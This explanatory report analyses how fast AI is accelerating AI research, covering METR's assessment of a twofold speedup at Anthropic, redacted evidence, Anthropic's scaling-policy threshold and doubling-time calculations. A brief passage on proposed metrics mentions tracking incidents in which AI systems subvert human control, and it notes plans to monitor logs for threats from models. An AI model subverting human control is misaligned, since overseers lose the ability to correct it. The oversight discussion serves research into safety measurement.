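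The maximum speeds that Forethought calculated for a fixed supply of compute also limit the doubling time. With a maximum of 30 times the current pace, a 52-week doubling time could not fall below about 12 days, and a four-month doubling time could not fall below four days, even if ideas did not get harder to find. With the sixfold maximum from the manufacturing estimate, neither could fall as low as a week.

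The main reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the number of useful experiments grows along with S, all of L counts again. This reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training run. A laboratory that uses each efficiency gain to train a more capable model on the same chips can then run no more of these experiments than before.

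It is unclear which of these is closer to the truth. Forethought mentions that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. This shows that small runs can predict how a chosen design will perform at a larger size, but choosing between new designs may be harder. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports research finding that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computation to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect what people were looking for. Developers expected more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that work best on a fixed number. AI researchers short of chips might search in a different direction and find more.

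Training time is another limit, because the largest runs can take three months or more. If software doubled every week during a 13-week run, the software would be about 8,000 times better by the end, and the new model would be obsolete before anyone used it. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because one result determines the next experiment. The growth equation leaves this out, and Ho and Whitfill note that it would allow infinitely many researchers to make infinite progress in five minutes.

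Forethought replies that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a stronger model. It could also keep improving an existing model with shorter rounds of training or better tools around it. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it. The delay still matters a great deal for weekly doubling, because nearly all of a week's improvement would have to come from changes that do not need a long training run.

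People may also remain necessary for some tasks. If research follows the Cobb-Douglas formula and AI has a weight of w, the condition for acceleration becomes w·L > B. AI then needs more than half of the total weight in the first case and more than five sixths in the second.

The reply is that this weight will rise as AI takes over more tasks, as it does in Jones's model, and that the rise will strengthen the feedback. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study of both software and hardware in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes these bottlenecks. But they acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks will hold research back. Agents are still poor at choosing research directions, and if that lasted for several years, the acceleration would probably be delayed until they improved.

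Training data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. AI research may work similarly, since agents can test many changes quickly. Fields such as biology depend more on slow, expensive physical experiments, so AI could get better at improving itself much faster than it gets better at medicine.

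There must be some limit to what software can achieve on a given number of chips, and returns will fall below 1 before AI reaches it. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. It expects training the first systems able to automate AI research to take far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching the limit, with returns getting worse along the way.

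When L is 1, as in one of the table's two cases, a limit in that range would probably come too late to prevent weekly doubling, because software has to improve by only about 3.4 orders of magnitude to get there. With an L of 0.6 and an initial doubling time of one year, it has to improve by 17 orders of magnitude, which is more than even the highest estimate allows. Starting from a doubling time of four months reduces this to about 12, which is possible only if the limit lies in the upper half of the range. So software may never reach weekly doubling unless returns are well above 1.

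## Measuring the speedup of a whole laboratory

Staff can misjudge their own productivity, and turning their estimates into a pace of research requires unconfirmed assumptions about bottlenecks. Another approach is to measure how fast a laboratory's models improve. This requires showing that improvement has sped up and that AI is the reason, rather than more compute, more staff or a lucky idea.

A laboratory's rate of progress doesn't show by itself how much AI helped. A laboratory that doubles its research staff may speed up without AI. And if progress would have slowed by a third because ideas are getting harder to find, AI tools that make research 1.5 times as fast would only keep the pace steady.

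### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with key employees. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
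- past gains in the efficiency of pretraining (the first main stage of training) and reinforcement learning
- training compute, headcount and records of which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents, and code output across the company
- staff surveys and Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup.

Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

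METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also used the interviews and unpublished data to reach its overall judgement. Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely in principle, because returns to research diminish and much of the progress depends on compute.

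METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted people, with some early signs of more independent work.

Staff reported the twelvefold productivity gain in informal Slack polls, by voting with emoji. The Indian Express notes that the figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the polls very little weight in its estimate for the whole company.

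### Evidence the public cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what the missing evidence was. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that readers had to trust its judgement far more than they should.

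Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster. If he is right, the speedup has causes that competitors could copy. These could be better ways of using AI in research or better training methods that people invented.

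The redactions limit outside checks on the cause of the speedup more than on its size. Outsiders can compare the index with public benchmarks, at least for released models, but they have no similar way to check the estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the speedup.

### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The estimate depends on the models and assumptions used. The figure for all developers comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

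| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate before the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, with those models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. The index has no natural unit, so a model that solves a few more hard tasks gains more points if the index places those tasks farther apart. Brinsa reports that when METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

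METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look too large. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

A slow starting period would also inflate the result. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal pace was 25% faster than the recorded one, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

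Unreleased models account for part of the measured speedup, including the three newest, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic had reported a speedup of about 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Mowshowitz concedes that, counting only public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

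Including unreleased models is reasonable, because a laboratory's progress does not depend on what it chooses to sell. METR could place them on the same timeline as released ones by the date most employees gained access. But outsiders can't test these models, and a few of them strongly affect the latest part of the trend.

The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast at mathematics and coding but more slowly at the judgement that research requires.

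METR also saw evidence that the index sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, yet Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement for internal use. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates the 1.5 points to about a month of progress, and suspects that Anthropic did not give Model 2 the full range of general skills because it was meant only for Anthropic's own staff.

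### Where the trend bends

To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to its index before a chosen model and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, reports that the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Because each score uses so much data, the choice of where the second line begins can matter more than errors in the scores.

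In Anthropic's April figures for Mythos Preview, the estimated speedup depends heavily on where the second trend line begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, reports that if the line begins at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. A different breakpoint gives a factor of 4.28 from the same scores.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the index rises by b points a year, and the newest model then lands J points above that line. If the second line begins T years before the new model, the ratio of the slopes is roughly

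ratio = 1 + J / (b × T)

The table uses a steady rise of 15 points a year and a jump of 6 points.

| Second line begins | Expected rise | Actual rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months before the new model | 2.5 points | 8.5 points | 3.4 |
| 5 months before | 6.25 points | 12.25 points | 2.0 |
| 12 months before | 15 points | 21 points | 1.4 |

The jump is the same size in every row, but a shorter second line looks steeper. Anthropic's data resembled this example. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about 1 point above it. That pattern fits a one-off jump, perhaps from training an unusually large model, at least as well as it fits a lasting change in the pace of progress.

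Later models help to distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration. If there had been only a single jump of 6 points, the ratio would have fallen to about 1.4 after a year. METR found 1.9. At the old rate of 15 points a year, that puts the newest models 13 or 14 points above the old trend, more than twice the size of the jump. This makes a lasting acceleration more likely, as METR also concluded. The comparison is approximate because the scores and the fitted lines change as Anthropic adds models.

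Investigators can reduce the problem by estimating the breakpoint from the data. In one of its tests, Epoch AI compares a single straight line with a line that bends once, and accepts the bend only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. This prevents anyone from picking the date that gives the most dramatic result, but a company that releases a few leading models a year still provides very few data points for locating the bend.

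### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute was still growing, but the baseline already includes growth at the old rate. This alone does not rule out an effect from extra experiment compute, which lets researchers test more ideas.

The effect of AI is harder to separate from that of hiring. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI becoming the main cause later.

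The effect of lucky ideas is even harder to separate from the effect of AI, because AI can make lucky ideas more likely. Another researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. If one of those extra experiments leads to a much better training method, the laboratory may credit the person who thought of it, even though they would never have tested it without AI.

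The 80 per cent estimate also affects how the result compares with other estimates. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, the laboratory would now progress at 1.2 without AI. The research speed multiplier is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.67.

| Speedup since the earlier period | AI's share of the increase | Research speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
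| 1.3 | 80 per cent | 1.23 |
| 2 | 50 per cent | 1.33 |
| 2 | 80 per cent | 1.67 |
| 3 | 80 per cent | 2.14 |

The central estimate of AI's contribution is therefore about 0.67 rather than 1, and the multiplier to compare with forecasts, such as Greenblatt's range of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, is about 1.7. This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period. If AI already supplied 5 per cent of the old pace, the multiplier rises to about 1.74, so the result depends much less on this assumption than on AI's share of the speedup.

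If METR is right that other factors caused much of the speedup in late 2025 and that AI causes most of it now, then either those factors have weakened or the total pace has continued to rise. A single straight line fitted to the whole year can't show which. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, and listed them as a reason its estimate might be too low.

### Anthropic's changing statements

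Anthropic's February risk report rested partly on the survey of 16 staff. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how badly people estimate such effects. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

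In April, Anthropic judged that its progress had sped up less than twofold, and it held the same view in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August view was that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, though it thought its models had helped sustain the faster pace afterwards.

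The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and said that the public version understated it. With uncertainty this large, 1.97 and 2 are practically the same. "Less than 2" accurately described the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

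Mowshowitz cites speedup estimates from two Anthropic system cards published in the autumn, at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and then about 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5. Both are estimates of how the pace changed over time, and they draw on much of the same data, so they should not be added to the August figure or treated as separate confirmations of it.

Anthropic also changed its account of whether it would notice an acceleration in time. On 26 October it told investors that it might identify one only after it had happened, and on 2 November it added that this had happened before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found the change by comparing versions of the company's stock-market prospectus. The admission is a reason to treat the earlier statements as lagging estimates, because the research behind a model is over by the time its scores enter the index.

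### What the policy threshold requires

The figure of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it in its voluntary safety rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company considers AI research automated enough to call for stronger safeguards in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several conditions:

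1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate.
2. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
3. Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

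Doubling the rate of AI progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, a gain of 81 times. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27 times. That is three years of algorithmic gains at the original rate, so algorithms would have to improve three times as fast.

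METR's figure of 1.9 does not show whether Anthropic has met these conditions. METR compares against the average pace before October 2025, while the policy also requires a doubling of the fastest pace sustained without significant AI help. If the earlier period was slow, the acceleration may be close to 2 by METR's comparison but well below 2 by Anthropic's. The attribution condition is much easier to meet, because AI only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the speedup.

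People with access to the evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. By November, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had read her colleagues' assessment and on that basis thought Anthropic had crossed it.

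On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet it. The next day, it announced in another version of the prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

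Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future. The policy explicitly allows a decision based on expectations, and waiting for the index could mean acting months too late. But the decision is hard to check, because Anthropic did not give the expected speedup or identify the models it had in mind, and the forecasts METR saw were among the redacted evidence.

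The determination is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expects, not an independent measurement showing that progress has doubled. The company has an incentive to impress investors with rapid progress, but it also has reasons to avoid declaring that it has reached a threshold that brings more scrutiny. Its plans at this threshold include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats from staff or models.

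McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training its next model from November to January to improve safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also called for legal limits on recursive self-improvement. The announcement shows that Anthropic takes further acceleration seriously, but it included no new estimate of the current speed.

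### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI is speeding up research generally, public records of new discoveries might show it. In August 2026, METR looked for a change in pace around the start of the year. It found that the discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply and mathematics had sped up somewhat, but it found no clear change in the optimisation of algorithms.

The counts of newly disclosed security flaws had already passed the previous year's totals.

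| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI was a confirmed source of 18 of the OpenSSL discoveries, but only 1.3 per cent of the Microsoft ones showed any sign of AI involvement. The number of severe flaws increased less than the number of minor ones. Across all software, disclosed flaws rose 45 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while flaws that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10 per cent. That gap may narrow, since attacks can come months or years after disclosure.

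In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers on a major research archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. Paper counts are a poor measure of value, so METR also checked established lists of open problems and found three that had been solved with AI in 2026. Such problems are solved too rarely to give a reliable rate.

METR also examined seven records of optimisation, which is closer to what AI researchers do, including two contests to train small models quickly. In the NanoGPT contest, AI had contributed five improvements, a fairly small share of the total. In the other, which uses the CIFAR-10 image collection, AI set a record by cutting training time about 23 per cent, but people had made comparable gains before. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 Elo points a year, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6 per cent faster.

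METR suggested several reasons why fields might differ. People may have spent much more on AI searches for security flaws, or current models may be better suited to finding them. Some fields also keep better records. Companies may hide their best algorithms. This is especially plausible for AI training, because Anthropic restricts the help its public models give with such work.

The companies have disclosed a few gains. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one component of Gemini's training 23 per cent faster. This cut total training time by only 1 per cent, so even a real discovery can have little effect on the whole process. The public record is therefore some evidence against very large, general gains in optimisation by August. It is only weak evidence against a doubling of progress inside Anthropic, where spending is higher, results stay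 private and the newest models arrived later.

### Measurements that could separate the causes

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies track how far AI has automated their research and the effects of that automation. Their metrics include how researchers spend their time, the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, defects in AI-produced work, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control.

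The last three mainly concern whether people can still oversee the work. A company that relied more on AI for important decisions while finding more defects in the AI's output would have reason to worry, however fast it was progressing. Counting defects also helps correct measures of output, because code that staff later have to repair contributes less than other code of the same length.

How researchers spend their time is more useful for finding the cause of a speedup. If AI is responsible, they should spend less time writing code and more time choosing experiments and checking results, a shift that hiring alone would not produce. The share of spending on capital is more ambiguous, because it rises whether a company buys chips for its AI agents or for larger training runs. It would be informative only if companies reported the two separately.

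None of these metrics alone measures how much AI affects progress. To measure that, an investigator would need to combine them with records like those METR saw, including headcount and the efficiency gain from each new method. The competing explanations predict different patterns.

| Measurement | If AI is the main cause | If hiring is the main cause | If one lucky idea is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
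| Researchers' time | shifts from coding to planning and review | little change | little change |
| Progress per researcher | rises | flat or falling | rises |
| Efficiency gains | more gains across many projects | more gains, in line with staff numbers | one gain accounts for most of the speedup |
| Teams that get a new model later | fall behind until they get it | no difference | no difference |

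An investigator could test the lucky-idea explanation by removing the largest gain from the record of individual gains and checking whether the rest still show an acceleration. This would show whether the speedup depends on a single event that might never happen again, but it would not identify the role of AI in finding each method.

The comparison in the last row comes closest to measuring what would have happened without AI. It requires a company to give a new model to some teams before others, preferably at random, and to compare their progress on similar problems. Amodei (2026) announced a related experiment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

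A two-week delay is too short to affect the capabilities index, and delaying access for everyone leaves no comparison group. Anthropic could still compare the number of useful experiments per researcher before and after access, while holding compute steady. A longer, staggered delay would give a much better estimate, but it would slow the company's progress. It would also measure only the benefit of the newest model over the previous one, not that of all the company's AI tools over none.

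Commercial secrecy doesn't have to prevent these measurements. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest giving sensitive metrics only to selected auditors or government officials. A company could also publish the number and size of its efficiency gains without describing the methods. Outsiders could then check whether a lucky idea explained the speedup, and competitors would learn little they could copy.

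## What successive estimates imply about the doubling time

Calculating a doubling time requires at least two estimates of the same quantity at different dates. No two public estimates of AI's contribution to research measure exactly the same quantity, but several are close enough to give a rough doubling time.

The earliest estimate dates from late 2024. The forecasters who later published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, asked four researchers at frontier AI companies by what factor AI was speeding up algorithmic progress, compared with having no AI models from after 2022. The median answer was 1.15.

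Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* gives separate guesses for engineering and for AI progress as a whole in early 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic implies a research speed multiplier of about 1.67 for October if AI caused 80 per cent of the speedup.

The table adds METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output, and self-reports from Anthropic's staff. The last column is the multiplier minus one.

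| Date | What the multiplier measures | Multiplier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Progress in algorithms, median of four frontier researchers | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| March 2025 | Value of technical workers' output, recalled a year later | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| January 2026 | Engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, Greenblatt's guess | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| March 2026 | Value of technical workers' output | 2 | 1 |
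| March 2026 | Productivity of Anthropic staff, self-reported | 4 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, Greenblatt's guess | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| April 2026 | AI progress as a whole, Greenblatt's guess | 1.15 to 1.2 | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| April to June 2026 | Labour at Anthropic, from code output | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| October 2026 | Progress at Anthropic, counting only AI's effect | 1.67 | 0.67 |
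| October 2026 | Productivity of Anthropic staff, self-reported | 12 | 11 |

Estimates for the same spring range from 0.15 to 3, mostly because they measure different things. Comparing an early figure from one kind of estimate with a late figure from another could therefore give almost any doubling time. Only three rows concern the pace of research itself: the 2024 survey, Greenblatt's guess for AI progress as a whole, and METR's assessment.

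### From late 2024 to October 2026

The doubling times below are calculated from these estimates and are not findings by METR or Greenblatt. If AI's contribution rose from 0.15 in November 2024 to 0.67 in October 2026, it doubled 2.15 times in 23 months, or about once every 11 months.

METR's range for Anthropic's pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. At the low end, AI's contribution would be 0.23 and the doubling time 39 months. At the high end, they would be 1.14 and 8 months. AI's contribution can also be measured against the old pace rather than against what Anthropic would achieve now without AI. It is then 80 per cent of the measured increase of 0.9 in Anthropic's benchmark index, or 0.72, which gives a doubling time of 10 months, with a range of 7 to 34.

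The estimates at the two ends differ in ways that bias the result. Some of the differences make the doubling time look too long:

- The survey question covered only algorithms, while METR estimated the improvement of whole models, which also comes from larger training runs. If algorithms make up two thirds of progress, the starting figure should be 0.10.
- Respondents may have confused the productivity of staff with the pace of progress. The forecasters thought that at least two of them had, and put their own figure for December 2024 at 1.05.
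- METR compared October 2026 with a period that ended in October 2025, when AI was already helping a little. Any help in that earlier period is missing from the later figure.

Other differences suggest that the doubling time is too short. The survey's respondents were not all at Anthropic, and Greenblatt expects AI to be speeding up engineering more there than at OpenAI, and much more than at Google DeepMind. An October estimate for the whole industry would therefore probably be lower. METR's figure also applies to well-specified tasks, on which models have improved most.

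In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord about the shape of the trend in Anthropic's scores. Ord allows for a single jump from Claude Mythos's much larger training run and finds that progress is otherwise only 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its case that Anthropic did not redact. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

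The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Contribution in 2024 | Contribution in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 0.15 | 0.67 | 11 months |
| Survey figure adjusted to cover all progress | 0.10 | 0.67 | 8 months |
| Forecasters' own figure for 2024 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 6 months |
| AI already supplied 5 per cent of the earlier pace | 0.15 | 0.74 | 10 months |
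| AI caused half of Anthropic's speedup, not 80 per cent | 0.15 | 0.33 | 20 months |
| Ord's reading of the test scores | 0.15 | 0.30 | 23 months |

The doubling time depends as much on the starting figure as on the disputed one at the end, and the starting figure comes from very few people. A fuller list of the researchers' answers, collected between November 2024 and March 2025, had five entries, ranging from just over 1.05 to 2. Using their median of 1.2 would lengthen the doubling time to 13 months. When the contribution is this small, a difference of 0.05 in the multiplier changes it by a third.

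A doubling time between six months and two years fits most of these variations. Monthly doubling fits none of them, because it would have multiplied the contribution by more than eight million over the 23 months. But the calculation gives only an average, so it could miss a recent burst of much faster growth.

### Other series

METR's survey of technical workers is useful here because the same people answered the same question about several dates. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the gain in their median answers (the multiplier minus 1) rose from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every 7 months. They expected this growth to slow sharply, as their forecast of a 2.5-fold multiplier for March 2027 would mean a doubling time of about 21 months.

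These answers concern people's own output, which does not translate directly into the pace of research. Converting one to the other makes little difference to the doubling time, because small gains in labour bring roughly proportional gains in research. If the multipliers applied to a laboratory's staff, Greenblatt's proposed formula for limited experiment compute would give contributions of about 0.10, 0.31 and 0.44, with doubling times of about 8 and 24 months between successive estimates.

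Errors in people's answers are a bigger problem. If respondents overestimated their output as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true multiplier for March 2025 was about 0.87. AI's contribution was then negative, and a doubling time that starts from a negative number has no meaning. When AI has only begun to help, an error can be larger than the whole gain, even if the same error would hardly matter once AI makes people ten times as productive.

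The series that cover only 2026 rise faster. Greenblatt's figures for engineering imply a doubling time of about 5 months, though they come from one person's judgement and cover only three months. Anthropic staff's self-reported multiplier rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, so the gain over working without AI (the multiplier minus one) doubled every 3.7 months. Because these multipliers are large, converting them to research pace lengthens the doubling time to about 5 months.

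The staff figures may not be comparable with the other estimates, because staff may have been judging only their current tasks. Greenblatt thought in April that those tasks might take 3 to 20 times as long without AI, far more than his 1.6-fold speedup. Redwood Research suggested that Anthropic define more precisely what it was asking about, and that a third party survey or interview Anthropic's employees and managers.

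### What forecasters expected

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, projected that AI would multiply the speed of research by 1.13 in April 2025, 1.21 in August and 1.30 in December, measured against AI models from 2022 or 2023. These figures imply a doubling time for AI's contribution of about 6 months between April and August, and about 8 months between August and December. According to Rodriguez, the speedup that METR found at Anthropic matches the one the scenario reaches in early 2027.

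The scenario's schedule was too fast for most of 2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later wrote that it had set its uplift estimate for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed developers down. The group thought uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for early 2025, which put actual uplift roughly eight months behind the scenario. It also said the absolute level was very uncertain.

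By October 2026, Anthropic had apparently caught up with the *AI 2027* scenario. Rodriguez and Mowshowitz both describe METR's result as some months ahead of the scenario, but that comparison counts the whole doubling of Anthropic's pace, including the part that METR did not attribute to AI. On a smooth path between the scenario's figures for December 2025 and early 2027, AI's contribution would have been about 0.7 in October 2026, almost the same as METR's central estimate of 0.67. If the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms, as the forecasters' survey question did, Anthropic was about four months ahead. METR's range is consistent with anything from about a year behind to half a year ahead.

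Naam argues that the scenario was much less accurate about the length of task that AI agents could complete, which grew far more slowly in OpenAI's real research work than the scenario predicted. Both findings can be true, because an assistant can greatly speed up research without completing long projects alone. The forecasters may therefore have been about right on the pace of research but expected agents to become independent too soon.

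Greenblatt expected a multiplier of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, which was too low. METR's central estimate of AI's contribution is 2.2 to 4.4 times as large as that multiplier implies. With a doubling time of 11 months, his forecast was one to two years behind. It would be correct only if the true multiplier were 1.23, the bottom of METR's range. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt says he was seriously wrong, and that he treats METR's report as a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

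Kwa's July forecast was for faster progress, and it is too early to check. He guessed that AI would double the pace of Anthropic's research once staff were about 3.5 times as productive, which he thought could happen within about a year. If the contribution keeps doubling every 11 months from 0.67, it will reach 1 in about April 2027.

The August 2025 forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues cite will take longer to settle. Experts gave a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. METR's closest equivalent is the rise in Anthropic's index, which after only a year was 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI's contribution kept doubling every 11 months and everything else stayed the same, the index would be rising three times as fast as before in about November 2027. On the lowest figures in METR's range, it would not reach that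 pace until 2036.

Those forecasters were therefore probably too cautious, but nobody can score their forecasts yet, because the index is an imperfect stand-in for effective compute and one company's pace may not be typical. People also generally expected slower progress at the time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of such forecasts, noted that on recent trends AI agents might match human researchers on difficult projects lasting months in "under a decade".

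### Whether the doubling time is getting shorter

The series for 2026 have doubling times of about 4 or 5 months, while the comparison that begins in 2024 gives 11 months. The difference could reflect acceleration, or it could equally come from comparing engineers' output with the pace of a whole laboratory.

A third estimate of research pace, for a date between 2024 and October 2026, should show whether growth sped up. The table lists three candidates. The one from Greenblatt is the middle of his range for April. The one from Kwa is his labour estimate for the second quarter, which Greenblatt's formula converts into a contribution of 0.44. The one for Anthropic is the speedup of 1.97 that METR calculated from one of the company's indicators in the August report, on the assumption that AI caused 80 per cent of that increase too.

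| Middle estimate | AI's contribution | Doubling time before it | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 0.175 | 76 months | 3 months |
| Kwa, May 2026 | 0.44 | 12 months | 8 months |
| Anthropic's indicator, August 2026 | 0.65 | 10 months | 54 months |

Every row has the same endpoints but a different middle estimate. With Greenblatt's estimate in the middle, growth becomes about 25 times as fast after it. With Kwa's, growth speeds up slightly, and with Anthropic's, it nearly stops. A middle estimate that is too high shortens the doubling time before it and lengthens the one after it, and an estimate that is too low has the opposite effect.

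Even a consistent series can mislead if it is short. When Kwa's simplest model is applied to Anthropic's quarterly code output, the gain over working without AI rises from 0.58 in the last quarter of 2025 to 1.41 and then 1.83 in the next two quarters. The implied doubling time is 2.3 months over the first interval and 8 months over the second. Most of the difference probably comes from the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview within the company, so a short series could suggest either a takeoff or a slowdown depending on whether it began just before or just after that model arrived.

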